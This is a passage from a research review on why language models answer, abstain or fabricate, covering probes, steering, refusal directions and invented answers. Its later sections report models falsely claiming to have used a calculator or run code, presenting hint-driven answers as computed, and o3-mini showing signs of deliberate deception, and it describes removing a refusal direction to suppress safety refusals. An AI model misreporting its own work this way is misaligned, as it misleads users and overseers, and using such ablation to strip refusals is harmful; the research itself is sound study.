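The model also abstained on 27% of the answerable questions, slightly more than on the unanswerable ones. A stronger internal sign of unanswerability did not go with more abstention. On average, the model's activity placed the questions it wrongly answered slightly further towards the unanswerable end than those on which it abstained (−1.82 against −1.47, with a spread of more than 1 within each group).

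The author offers three explanations. Training on human feedback may have taught the model that any answer is better than none, as scoring rules that reward guesses would. The training data may contain too few examples of people writing that they don't know. Or the direction the probe found may track something that accompanies unanswerability, such as how plausible the question sounds, rather than unanswerability itself. The author also speculates that odd questions put the model into a sillier persona, which could explain why the sign was stronger on questions it answered. None of these ideas has been tested on the model. A small Qwen model classified the replies, with only 15 checked by hand.

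The best-supported possibility is that the probe tracks something else. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) examined five assistant models on SelfAware, including Llama 3.1 8B, and likewise found that probes identified unanswerable questions almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier given only the words of the question, and no model activity, reached 0.87. The unanswerable questions in SelfAware are often philosophical, so a probe can do well by recognising their style.

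For a harder test, Wagner used 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which rested on a false premise. Classifying the questions by their words alone now gave an AUROC of 0.59, and probes on the models' activity gave 0.69 to 0.73. A simpler method, based on the difference between the average activity on the two kinds of question, reached 0.74 to 0.78. The models' confidence in their answers was close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.58. False premises can therefore be detected from the models' activity, but much less reliably than the results on SelfAware suggest.

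When Wagner told a model to check for false premises, it still made poor use of this information, challenging sound and false premises alike. Giving the instruction only when a probe flagged the question tripled the share of challenges that were justified. This is some of the clearest evidence for a gap between internal signs and behaviour, because the model's replies did not reflect a moderately reliable sign that it had available.

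Wagner's results also help explain the strange abstention rates in the informal study. In SelfAware, a question is "answerable" if an answer exists, whether or not the model knows it. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 42% of the answerable questions correctly in Wagner's tests, so many of its abstentions on them may have been appropriate. The signal that separated answerable from unanswerable questions hardly distinguished the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. A model therefore seems to represent "this question has no answer" separately from "I don't know the answer", and a sign of one need not trigger the same response as a sign of the other.

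### From the sign to the reply

Researchers can make a model act on such a sign by strengthening it. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) used the same kind of difference in average activity to find a direction for unanswerability, and steering models along it made them abstain. As with the steering experiments on unfamiliar names, this doesn't show that models rely on the direction in ordinary use.

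Che and Li tested how much a similar direction, which separates known from unknown names, contributes to abstention. They altered the model's activity at an earlier layer so that an unknown name looked more like a known one, which reduced abstention. They then kept that change but restored the direction to its original value at layer 15. This reversed only 26% of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B and 9% in Gemma 2 2B. Most of the effect apparently did not depend on the direction at that layer, though other components may have compensated for the edit. Che and Li also cite work by Galeone and colleagues in which the direction that detects invented entities differs from the one that makes a model decline. A probe can therefore find a very clear sign that a name is unknown in a direction that has little effect on the reply.

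In reasoning models, however, the internal leaning and the reply seem to agree better. These models may notice during their reasoning that a question is unanswerable, but *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* reports that, at points where they could have stopped reasoning, they gave "I don't know" a lower probability on average before invented answers than before correct abstentions.

### Abstaining by default and answering by default

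Lindsey and colleagues describe abstention as Haiku's default, meaning that the model abstains when nothing indicates that it knows the answer. This does not necessarily contradict the early pressure to answer that Nguyen and colleagues found in other models, because "early" refers to which contributions come first in the network.

A model can abstain by default and still have a margin that rises and then falls across its layers. Haiku's sport pathway was active even for Michael Batkin, but the abstention pathway outweighed it. If the sport pathway affected the output in earlier layers than the abstention pathway did, Haiku's margin would also rise and then fall. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern on the questions where their models abstained.

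Each method could also miss what the other finds. Haiku's "known answer" features work largely by inhibiting the "can't answer" features. The margin's contributions include only direct effects on the output, so this inhibition would appear only as some later component pushing less towards abstaining. A single MLP sublayer may contain some features that promote answers and others that promote apologies, and its contribution shows only their sum. The margin covers thousands of questions and the Haiku graphs only a handful, but the margin gives much less detail about each question.

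The type of question probably matters more than the method. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes abstaining because the question has a problem from abstaining because the model lacks the knowledge, and places the Haiku circuit in the second category. The unanswerable question about the Scottish election, unlike the one about Batkin, mentions nothing unfamiliar, and the passage discusses well-known parties. In a model with Haiku's circuit, recognition features might well suppress abstention on this question, as they seem to have done for Andrej Karpathy. The account of Haiku would then predict an unsupported answer.

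Wagner provides some direct evidence for this difference in Gemma 2 2B. The model's confidence in its answers distinguished questions about invented countries from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 0.90. On the Reddit questions with false premises, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. The model was less confident when it did not recognise a name, but not when a question contained a false premise about something familiar.

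Training probably also explains some of the differences between models. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Ministral 3 14B wrongly leaned towards abstaining on only 9% of answerable questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 46%, so even these ten models don't share a default. The experiments included no base models, so we can't tell from them whether the early pressure to answer comes from pre-training. A pre-training origin would fit the tendency of base models to guess.

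Prompts can also affect whether a model answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that offering "Unknown" as an option makes assistant models choose it even for questions they can otherwise answer. The models chose the option almost as often when it was replaced with a meaningless one, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". With the option removed, they answered 52.5–83.4% of the affected questions correctly. The tendency to choose "Unknown" arose in later layers and was stronger after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The late correction was too strong in these experiments, but too weak in the unsupported answers that Nguyen and colleagues studied.

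Given the existing evidence, both accounts could therefore be true. To test this directly, researchers could ask the same model questions about unknown names and unanswerable questions about familiar things, and track its recognition features and its margin. If the accounts are compatible, recognition features should be active when the model wrongly answers questions about familiar things, and suppressing those features should strengthen the late push towards abstaining.

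## Is abstaining for lack of knowledge the same process as refusing a harmful request?

Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises both when it has no information about a person and when it refuses a harmful request. These apologies could come from one process or two. If one process produces both, training a model to refuse harmful requests could also change how often it abstains on ordinary questions, and reducing needless safety refusals could increase fabrication. The evidence so far suggests that models detect harm and missing knowledge separately, but that the two processes share some of the later steps that produce the reply.

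### From one refusal direction to several

Later comparisons of abstention and refusal use a method from earlier research on safety refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activity over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and treated the difference between the two averages as a direction. Removing this direction from the activity of open chat models sharply reduced their refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They concluded that a single direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

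Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched more widely for directions that affect refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They found regions, which they call concept cones, in which every direction affects refusal. They also found several independent directions, meaning that intervening on one doesn't change how the model uses another. Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other. A single direction can therefore control refusal without being the whole mechanism.

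Removing the original direction also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, in all seven models that Wollschläger and colleagues tested. Removing a more precisely targeted direction lowered scores about 40% less on average, so part of the original loss probably came from unrelated content mixed into the first direction. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of declining are connected, also because TruthfulQA isn't mainly a test of abstention.

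### Features for harmful requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs for 200 harmful requests and found several dozen features that regularly influenced Haiku's refusals. The features fell into loose groups, which the researchers take as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

Some of these features respond to particular dangers, such as software backdoors, and are active mostly on text like that used in pre-training. They feed more general features, which lead to refusal and are active mainly in dialogue, when a user asks for something harmful. Feature dictionaries trained only on pre-training text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pre-training, and that assistant training connects them to a general feature for harmful requests.

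This resembles the account of Gemma 2, in which assistant training connected abstention to a recognition mechanism from the base model. But base models may already have some tendency to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which base models refused a substantial share of harmful requests. This suggests that assistant training strengthens existing circuitry.

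In Haiku, the two kinds of declining also seem to start in opposite ways. The "can't answer" features appear to be active by default until a familiar name suppresses them, whereas the harmful-request features activate only in response to a specific danger. Both lead to the same first token, "I", and they could also share a step just before it.

### Judging harm and deciding to decline

Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens between the request and the reply.

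To distinguish harm from refusal, one study used harmless requests that a model had refused and harmful ones it had accepted. At the end of each request, the model's activity mostly resembled its activity on other requests that were equally harmful or harmless. At the end of the formatting that follows the request, it resembled activity on other requests that received the same response. A model can therefore refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless, much as models sometimes answer a question despite internal signs that the question is unanswerable.

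Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second, and compared them by cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. In Llama 2 it averaged about 0.1.

Steering along either direction could make a model decline harmless requests, so the researchers designed a test in which the two should have different effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Steering Qwen2 along the harmfulness direction changed its answer about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Other models gave similar results.

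This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects a judgement about the request. The refusal direction seems to make negative replies more likely in general. Subtracting it tended to make Qwen2 answer "Certainly" about harmless requests, although the requests had not become more harmful.

The harmfulness directions also varied more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did. Different judgements about harm thus seem to lead to a similar response, and missing knowledge might lead to it too.

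### Three reasons to decline

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa test this in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They compare three reasons to decline. For each reason, they use pairs of questions that share a template and differ only in the part that gives the model that reason.

| Reason | Should decline | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
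| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (an invented title) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Conflict with human values | A request for a tutorial on something harmful | A request for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan |

Earlier studies often took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another, so the difference between the two groups' averages could include differences in topic or style. The matched pairs remove much of this unwanted variation, although the meal-plan example shows that the topic still changes in the third kind of pair.

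For each reason and each layer, the researchers compute a difference in means from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt:

*r* = average *x* on questions to decline − average *x* on questions to answer

They divided *r* by its length to get an "abstention direction" and steered the model by adding *m* times that direction, where *m* could be negative. They computed each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, using a language model to judge whether each reply was an abstention.

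Most of the results are for Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode. With *m* at 16, adding a direction in the middle layers raised abstention on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented things. The model already declined all the harmful test requests, so refusals there couldn't rise. In all three cases, adding a direction also made the model decline more questions it should have answered, and subtracting one lowered abstention. Random directions had no clear effect.

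For example, when asked "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?", Qwen3-4B confidently answered 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, it noted in its reasoning that there were several pieces of legislation and asked which bill the user meant.

The effects were nearly the same across layers with the reasoning mode switched off. The researchers used smaller values of *m* in Llama 3.2 3B, where the unscaled differences between averages were about a tenth as long, and the effects again grew with steering strength. Directions from matched pairs had larger effects than directions from unrelated datasets, but the test questions were constructed in the same way as the matched pairs, which may have favoured the matched directions.

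### Effects of one direction on other kinds of declining

The directions also affected questions they weren't computed from. In Qwen3-4B, steering along the missing-knowledge or human-values direction changed abstention on both of the other types of question. Steering along the ambiguity direction changed abstention on missing-knowledge questions but not on harmful requests.

In one case, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model normally reasoned that it didn't recall the character and expressed uncertainty. With the human-values direction subtracted, it reasoned that she was one of the main characters and named an actress who doesn't exist. An intervention aimed at safety refusals had caused a fabrication in response to a harmless question.

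Despite these effects, the directions overlap only slightly. The cosine was 0.190 between missing knowledge and human values, 0.163 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.092 between ambiguity and human values. These figures compare the directions with the largest effects, which came from layers 17 to 20. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. But pushing the model 16 units along the human-values direction moves it only about 3 units along the missing-knowledge direction (16 × 0.19).

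Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it can't explain why some effects went only one way. The human-values direction changed abstention on ambiguous questions, but the ambiguity direction didn't change safety refusals. Perhaps the model refused harmful requests by too wide a margin for a small push to overcome, while it abstained on ambiguous questions by a narrower margin.

### Why estimates of the overlap differ

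*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found much more overlap. The researchers built 213 sets of four matched prompts: one the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one it should decline for safety, and a control for each that it should answer. In one template, the user asks how to find a phone number. The target is fictional or otherwise unsupported in the knowledge version, and real but sensitive in the safety version. They tested the assistant versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a copy of each that they had fine-tuned on both kinds of refusal.

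| Study | Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Itai and colleagues | Missing knowledge and human values | 0.19 |
| Joad and colleagues | 11 kinds of declining | Mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Son and colleagues | Missing knowledge and safety | 0.70–0.79 |

The choice of prompts may account for much of the gap between the first and last rows. Son and colleagues kept a set only if all six models declined both prompts and answered both controls, so their directions include the difference between declining and answering. Itai and colleagues sorted questions by what the model should do, whether or not it did so. Son and colleagues' knowledge questions also come from sensitive areas such as personal data and cybersecurity, where a model might partly be reacting to possible harm. They also report the layer where the overlap was greatest.

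They also split each direction, scaled to a length of 1, into a shared part with a length of 0.92–0.95 and a smaller specific part. These lengths follow directly from the cosines, so they are not further evidence of a large overlap. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a shared part with a length of 0.71 by this method.

The middle row covers incomplete requests, requests for abilities the model lacks, and several kinds of harm, so it doesn't isolate missing knowledge. Most of its directions were also computed against the same harmless requests, which makes them more alike. If the averages for two kinds of declined request are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three points form an equilateral triangle. The cosine between the two directions is then 0.5, even if the two kinds of request have nothing special in common.

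Joad and colleagues found that steering along any of the 11 directions had a similar effect. In Gemma 2 9B, each made the model decline at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests, which left little room for differences to appear at that steering strength. When they removed the safety direction instead, safety refusals mostly disappeared, but the model still declined roughly 30–50% of the other kinds of request, so those refusals must depend partly on something else.

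### A shared decision or shared wording?

The overlap could mean that separate judgements lead to one general decision to decline, or it could just reflect the similar words models use in both cases. All three studies measured activity at or near the end of the prompt, where a model is preparing its next token.

Some of the overlap is clearly in wording. In the final layer of a fine-tuned Llama model, the shared direction found by Son and colleagues promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed "yes" and "sure". *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports a similar problem with a probe that separated abstentions from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B. Nearly all of the abstentions opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the probe was detecting that the model was about to write that phrase.

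The test by Zhao and colleagues could help here if researchers adapted it to ask a model whether a question is beyond its knowledge, with "Certainly" meaning yes. A direction that represents this judgement should push the answer towards "Certainly", while one that only favours negative replies should push it towards "No".

Wording is unlikely to explain everything, though. In the Susie Trenton example, the intervention changed what the model claimed in its reasoning, before the final answer. Joad and colleagues also found that their directions produced different styles of declining. Some led the model to stress that it isn't human, others to express confusion or raise legal and moral objections. Sparse autoencoders showed a small core of features common to many kinds of declining, and a larger number tied to particular styles or subjects. Some of the common features looked like features for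 harm in one dataset and for missing abilities in another, as we would expect if they represented declining in general.

Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to declining and then, in its last layers, specifies why. In those layers, the difference between the two directions separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words such as "presently". But a model has to detect an invented name or a harmful request before it can decline because of it, and they also found differences between the two kinds with probes from early layers onwards. The last layers may therefore affect how the model expresses the reason, not what the reason is.

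Those probes also transferred better from safety prompts to knowledge prompts than in the other direction. Probes trained to separate safety refusals from their controls were right on 80–86% of the knowledge prompts. Probes trained on knowledge prompts were right on only 58–63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would score 50%. The knowledge probes may have learned to spot invented names, which wouldn't help with harmful requests about real things.

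Fine-tuning experiments give more direct evidence of a connection. Son and colleagues tested differently trained versions of Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary factual questions.

| Additional training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Safety examples only | 45% | 13% | 42% |
| Knowledge examples only | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 67% | 9% | 24% |

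Training on safety examples alone more than tripled abstention on trivia. Correct and wrong answers both fell by about a third, so the model became more reluctant to answer in general but no better at recognising what it didn't know. Some of the change may be damage from the fine-tuning, since the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 71% to 57%, though its score on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, rose slightly from 48% to 51%. When the model was trained on knowledge examples before safety examples, wrong answers fell by more than half while correct answers hardly changed. A model can evidently learn to abstain selectively, even if abstaining for lack of knowledge and refusing harmful requests share part of their mechanism.

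## Where does the content of a fabricated answer come from?

A model that answers without having the information still has to produce a particular sport, date or paper title. Much of a fabricated answer may still be accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had no basis for linking Michael Batkin to pickleball, but it correctly described pickleball as a paddle sport that combines elements of tennis, badminton and table tennis.

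### When the model knows nothing about the subject

The word "sport" in a question is enough to make Haiku more likely to output the names of sports, so the question supplies the type of answer and the model only has to pick a sport. It is less obvious what an unfamiliar name contributes.

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, looked at this in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. Like Geva and colleagues, Tuomi turns residual stream vectors into rankings of vocabulary tokens. Common words such as "not" and "more" often dominate these rankings in the middle layers, so Tuomi first subtracts the vectors of two closely matched prompts:

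Δ*h* = *h*(real name) − *h*(invented name)

Whatever the two prompts have in common cancels out, so the top-ranked tokens are those the real name promotes more, and the bottom-ranked tokens are those the invented name promotes more.

The prompts gave a name and a year of birth, followed by "invented the" or "discovered". Phi-2 completed all of them with something specific.

| Name | Continuation | Tokens that set the name apart (layer 28) |
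|---|---|---|
| Nikola Tesla | Tesla coil | Tesla, alternating, electric |
| Ludvig von Vogelkirche (invented) | first practical electric motor | Vog, von |
| Marie Curie | the elements polonium and radium | radio, Radiation, radioactive |
| Helena Brandström (invented) | a new species of moth | Brand, M, H |

The real names produced facts, while the invented names produced only fragments of the names themselves. Comparing each name with the words "A person" in the same sentence gave the same result. Vogelkirche's name is seven tokens longer than Tesla's, which could distort the subtraction, so Tuomi repeated the test with Halvard Kessler, an invented name of matching length. The real names again produced facts, including "gravity" for Newton, and the invented name produced only fragments and unrelated words.

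The model must therefore have based "electric motor" on something other than knowledge about Vogelkirche. The most likely source is the rest of the prompt, since an electric motor is a reasonable guess for an inventor born in 1859. The subtraction can't show this directly, because it removes the contribution of any words the two prompts share.

An example with mountains has the same limitation. Tuomi described both Mount Cook and the invented Mount Silverhorn as the tallest peak in New Zealand's Southern Alps. Phi-2 gave Mount Cook's correct height, 3,724 metres, and put Silverhorn at about 2,800 metres. It was nearly as certain about the invented height as the real one. The entropy of its predictions, which is higher when probability is spread over more options, was 2.36 for Silverhorn and 2.14 for Cook. Compared with Silverhorn, Mount Cook brought up words such as "volcano" and "climbers".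 Silverhorn brought up "1100", "1200" and "1300", which shows that the model was preparing to give a number but not why it chose 2,800.

Tuomi built the pairs by hand and presents the most illustrative of several hundred readings. The comparison of real and invented names covers only one model. The method can also miss weak signals. Tuomi estimates that a token must account for about 0.9% of the squared length of Δ*h* to stand out from chance, so Phi-2 may have more associations with these names than the rankings show.

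### Relations that make guessing easy

If the question supplies the type of answer, guessing should be easier for some questions than others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, propose that how easy guessing is depends on how the model represents the relation between a subject and an object, such as a company and its CEO or a star and its constellation.

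They build on the finding that some relations are approximately linear, meaning that the same formula turns the vector *s* of any subject into roughly the vector *o* of its object:

*ô* = *W* *s* + *b*

The matrix *W* and the constant vector *b* depend on the relation but not on the subject. For constellations, the same *W* and *b* should map a star in Orion to "Orion" and a star in Scorpius to "Scorpius".

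To measure how linear a relation is, the researchers took real pairs of subjects and objects, and recorded the subject's vector in a middle layer and the object's in a late one. They fitted *W* and *b* on three quarters of the pairs, with a penalty on large weights because there were fewer pairs than dimensions. On the remaining quarter, they calculated

Δcos = average of [cos(*ô*, *o*) − cos(*s*, *o*)]

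The score measures how much closer the formula's prediction is to the correct object than the unchanged subject vector is. If the subject vector has a cosine of 0.1 with the correct object and the prediction has a cosine of 0.8, that pair contributes 0.7 to the score. The paper gives scores of 0.94 for the country of a landmark, 0.92 for a star's constellation, 0.69 for a person's father and 0.62 for a company's CEO.

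For the main test, Lu and colleagues invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations, including a company called Dalete Systems and a star called Bolo-03459. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible matches for only five of the 3,000. The researchers told four assistant models to answer in a single short phrase, and counted any specific answer as a hallucination, even a hedged one. A Gemini model classified the replies, and its labels matched the researchers' own on all 200 replies they checked by hand.

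Models fabricated more often when the relation was more linear. Across the 15 relations, the correlation between Δcos and the share of fabricated answers was 0.58 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.60 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.66 in Gemma 7B and 0.84 in Mistral 7B. Linearity accounts for roughly a third to 70% of the variation between relations in these four models. The correlation was 0.90 in a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 in one with 123 billion. It was higher in the base version of Llama (0.81) than in the assistant version, so assistant training probably doesn't create the pattern.

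The proposed explanation is that the formula gives a result for any subject, even one the model has never encountered. The vector for Bolo-03459 may encode little more than that it is a star, but adding *b* could still bring the result close to the constellations, giving the model a plausible answer, in this case Scorpius. With a less linear relation, such as a person's father, the model needs information about the particular subject. Without it, no candidate stands out, and the model may abstain more readily.

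Lu and colleagues found a related result with real subjects. Of 13,960 answers that did not match the reference answer, 81% were at least of the right type. The share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. When asked which company developed the iISO flash shoe, a mount for camera flashes, a model answered Nike, a real company famous for making shoes. When asked for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, a model named a "Salomon Menuhin", who doesn't seem to exist.

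The scoring explains some of this second pattern, because an invented person did not count as an answer of the right type. A model can easily make up a father but not a continent, so the scoring favors relations with few possible answers.

Short lists of possible answers are also the main rival explanation for the fabrications about invented subjects, because a relation with few possible answers may be easy both to guess and to fit with a formula. The researchers controlled for this with several measures of how varied the real answers were. Linearity still predicted fabrication with five of the six controls, but not when they controlled only for the effective number of answers. This number would be seven if the answers were spread evenly over seven continents, and lower if most of them were Europe. With only 15 relations, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

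The correlation also doesn't show that models use such a formula when they fabricate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not check whether the fitted formula predicts the models' answers for the invented names. A direct test would be to change *s* or the formula's output inside the model and see whether the invented answer changes.

Even if the explanation is right, a model that has a plausible answer available doesn't have to give it. When the researchers told the models to answer only if they knew and otherwise to reply "I don't know", most of them fabricated no answers or almost none. Linear relations also help with real subjects, where the models answered questions about them correctly more often. The structure that helps a model recall the right country for a real landmark may also supply a country for the nonexistent Tedoso Hall.

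### When the model knows the right answer

Models sometimes give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated these errors from those caused by missing knowledge. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

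They first asked each question six times, taking the model's most likely answer and five random samples. They counted a question as known if all six answers were correct and unknown if none were, and dropped the rest. They then repeated the known questions with different text around them and counted how often the model got them wrong.

| Change to the prompt | Errors on known TriviaQA questions | Errors on known Natural Questions |
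|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be factual and precise | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Request in the voice of a made-up persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Story with typos about a weak student who only needs to pass | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three wrong answers to other questions | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

Even when the prompt asked for factual answers, the models missed roughly one in 20 of the known TriviaQA questions and one in ten of the known Natural Questions. This prompt had one worked example, while the test of knowledge had three, so the change in wording may not have caused all of these errors.

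In the published examples, each wrong answer is of the right type and closely associated with something in the question. Gemma first correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, then called it a "pentagon". Llama's answer for Greenland's national animal changed from the polar bear to the Arctic fox, and Mistral's answer for the location of the Java Trench changed from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

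Earlier findings on recall suggest how these errors could arise, though Simhi and colleagues did not trace them inside the models. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found that models recall facts through several independent mechanisms, whose contributions add up to favor the correct attribute. A wrong answer that fits most parts of the question would also get support from several of these mechanisms. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "Greenland" adds 3 to the score of "polar bear" and 2.8 to that of "Arctic fox", while "national animal" adds 2 to the bear and 1.9 to the fox. The bear then scores 5 and the fox 4.7. If extra text in the prompt adds 0.4 to the fox, its score rises to 5.1 and the model gives the wrong answer, even though it has lost no knowledge.

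A near tie between the right and wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, because it should leave the model uncertain. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes errors that models make with high certainty even though they know the right answer. *HACK* (2025) reports that these make up 9–43% of the errors models make despite knowing the right answer, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. In those cases the changed prompt must have favoured the wrong answer by a wide margin.

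An association can also supply the answer when the model has learned a lot about a subject but perhaps not the fact in question. For example, Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper from his field. Nike may be a similar case, with the association coming from the word "shoe".

The remedy for a fabricated answer depends on whether the model has the relevant fact. Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to give factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9–51% of the errors where the model had the fact, but only about 1–3% of the errors where it didn't. Part of the difference comes from how they selected the questions. The model had already answered those in the first group correctly under another prompt, so almost any change back towards that prompt might help. Still, the result supports the idea that a better prompt can recover a fact the model has,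 while a missing fact has to come from outside the model.

### Invented accounts of the model's own work

A model can also fabricate an account of how it reached an answer. Many models write out intermediate steps that look like a record of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues compared the steps Haiku wrote for three arithmetic problems with its attribution graphs for the same problems.

One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that Haiku computed the square root of 64 and got its answer from that, so the written step described what the model did.

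Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of any calculation, and the researchers conclude that the model was probably just guessing. They call this "bullshitting", a term discussed in a later section. As with the sport in the Batkin example, the problem required an answer of a certain kind, and the model supplied one. The claim about the calculator may have a similar origin, since people who report the cosine of a large number have usually used a calculator.

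Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method is incomplete and that Haiku may have done some computation they couldn't see. For instance, it could have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random angle is most often close to 1 or −1. The cosine is within 0.1 of one of those values for about 29% of angles, and within 0.1 of zero for only about 6%. Such a guess would be better than a random one, but Haiku still wouldn't have calculated the cosine.

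In the third problem, Haiku needed the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. According to the graph, Haiku worked backward from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 and writing the result, 0.8, as the value of the cosine. Its written steps nevertheless presented the answer as following from the cosine.

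The cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 is fairly close. Someone who checked only the number might take 0.8 for a rounded result, so evidence about how the model produced it matters.

The researchers tested this account by inhibiting features in the model. Inhibiting the features for dividing 4 by 5, or those that promote "8" as the next digit, made answers beginning with 8 less likely. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 also moved the answer away from 0.8. The researchers then varied the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Haiku's steps consistently ended at the suggested answer. In the square root problem, it always found that the root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

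Changing the hint changed the result as predicted from the graph, which is strong evidence that the hint determined the intermediate value. This doesn't explain why Haiku used the hint. That probably depends on attention, which these graphs don't explain. The researchers describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they had a clear guess about what they would find. It is still unknown whether a similar analysis could expose an invented calculation that nobody suspected.

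Reasoning models have given more elaborate false accounts of their own work. In 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. One possible explanation, Transluce suggested, is that the model no longer had access to its reasoning from earlier turns when the user asked about it. If so, a model asked how it got a number would lack the information to answer, much as it does when asked about Michael Batkin, and could only make up a plausible method.

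Halstead and Westover favour a different explanation for similar behaviour in o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They gave it code to work through by hand, stressed that the answer mattered, and told it to follow the algorithm exactly. They write that a model will sometimes claim to have done a task that is beyond its abilities. If the model doesn't show its reasoning, it can be unclear whether this is a hallucination, an attempt to please the user or deliberate deception. They report frequent signs of intentional deception in o3-mini's written reasoning. They suggest that this could result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written safety rules, but they also propose alternative hypotheses and ways to test them.

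If a model's reasoning mentions passing off a guess as a result, that is better evidence of deception than a false claim in the final answer. But it isn't proof, because the cosine examples show that a model's written steps don't always match its computation. Haiku's invented calculator and o3-mini's claims may have different causes even if they look alike to a user.

### How early words constrain later ones

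Each new token has to fit the text before it, so an invented detail near the start can shape everything that follows. Zhang and colleagues described one form of this in 2023 and called it snowballing. According to Simhi and colleagues' summary of that finding, a model that has stated a wrong fact is more likely to then give a wrong explanation for it.

The most disruptive prompt in the experiment by Simhi and colleagues tested a related effect. They used ChatGPT to create 20 questions with wrong answers that resembled the correct ones, such as helium for the element with the symbol H, and put three of these question-answer pairs before each test question. In Gemma, the error rate on known TriviaQA questions rose to 15.9%, four times the rate with the instruction to be factual. In Llama, it doubled to 10.6%.

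This shows that mistakes in the text can lead to further mistakes on questions the model can answer. It less clearly shows snowballing in the original sense. The researchers supplied the mistakes, which concerned other questions and all followed the same pattern, so the model may have been imitating examples in which near misses were the expected answers. The added instruction to ignore problems in the text corrected about half of these errors in Mistral but only 9–15% in Gemma, so Mistral, at least, could evidently still give many of the right answers.

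A wrong start also doesn't have to lead to more errors. Once Haiku had written "Pickleball", it could naturally continue with an accurate description of the sport. If it had instead been asked when Batkin took up pickleball, any specific answer would have been a second fabrication based on the first.

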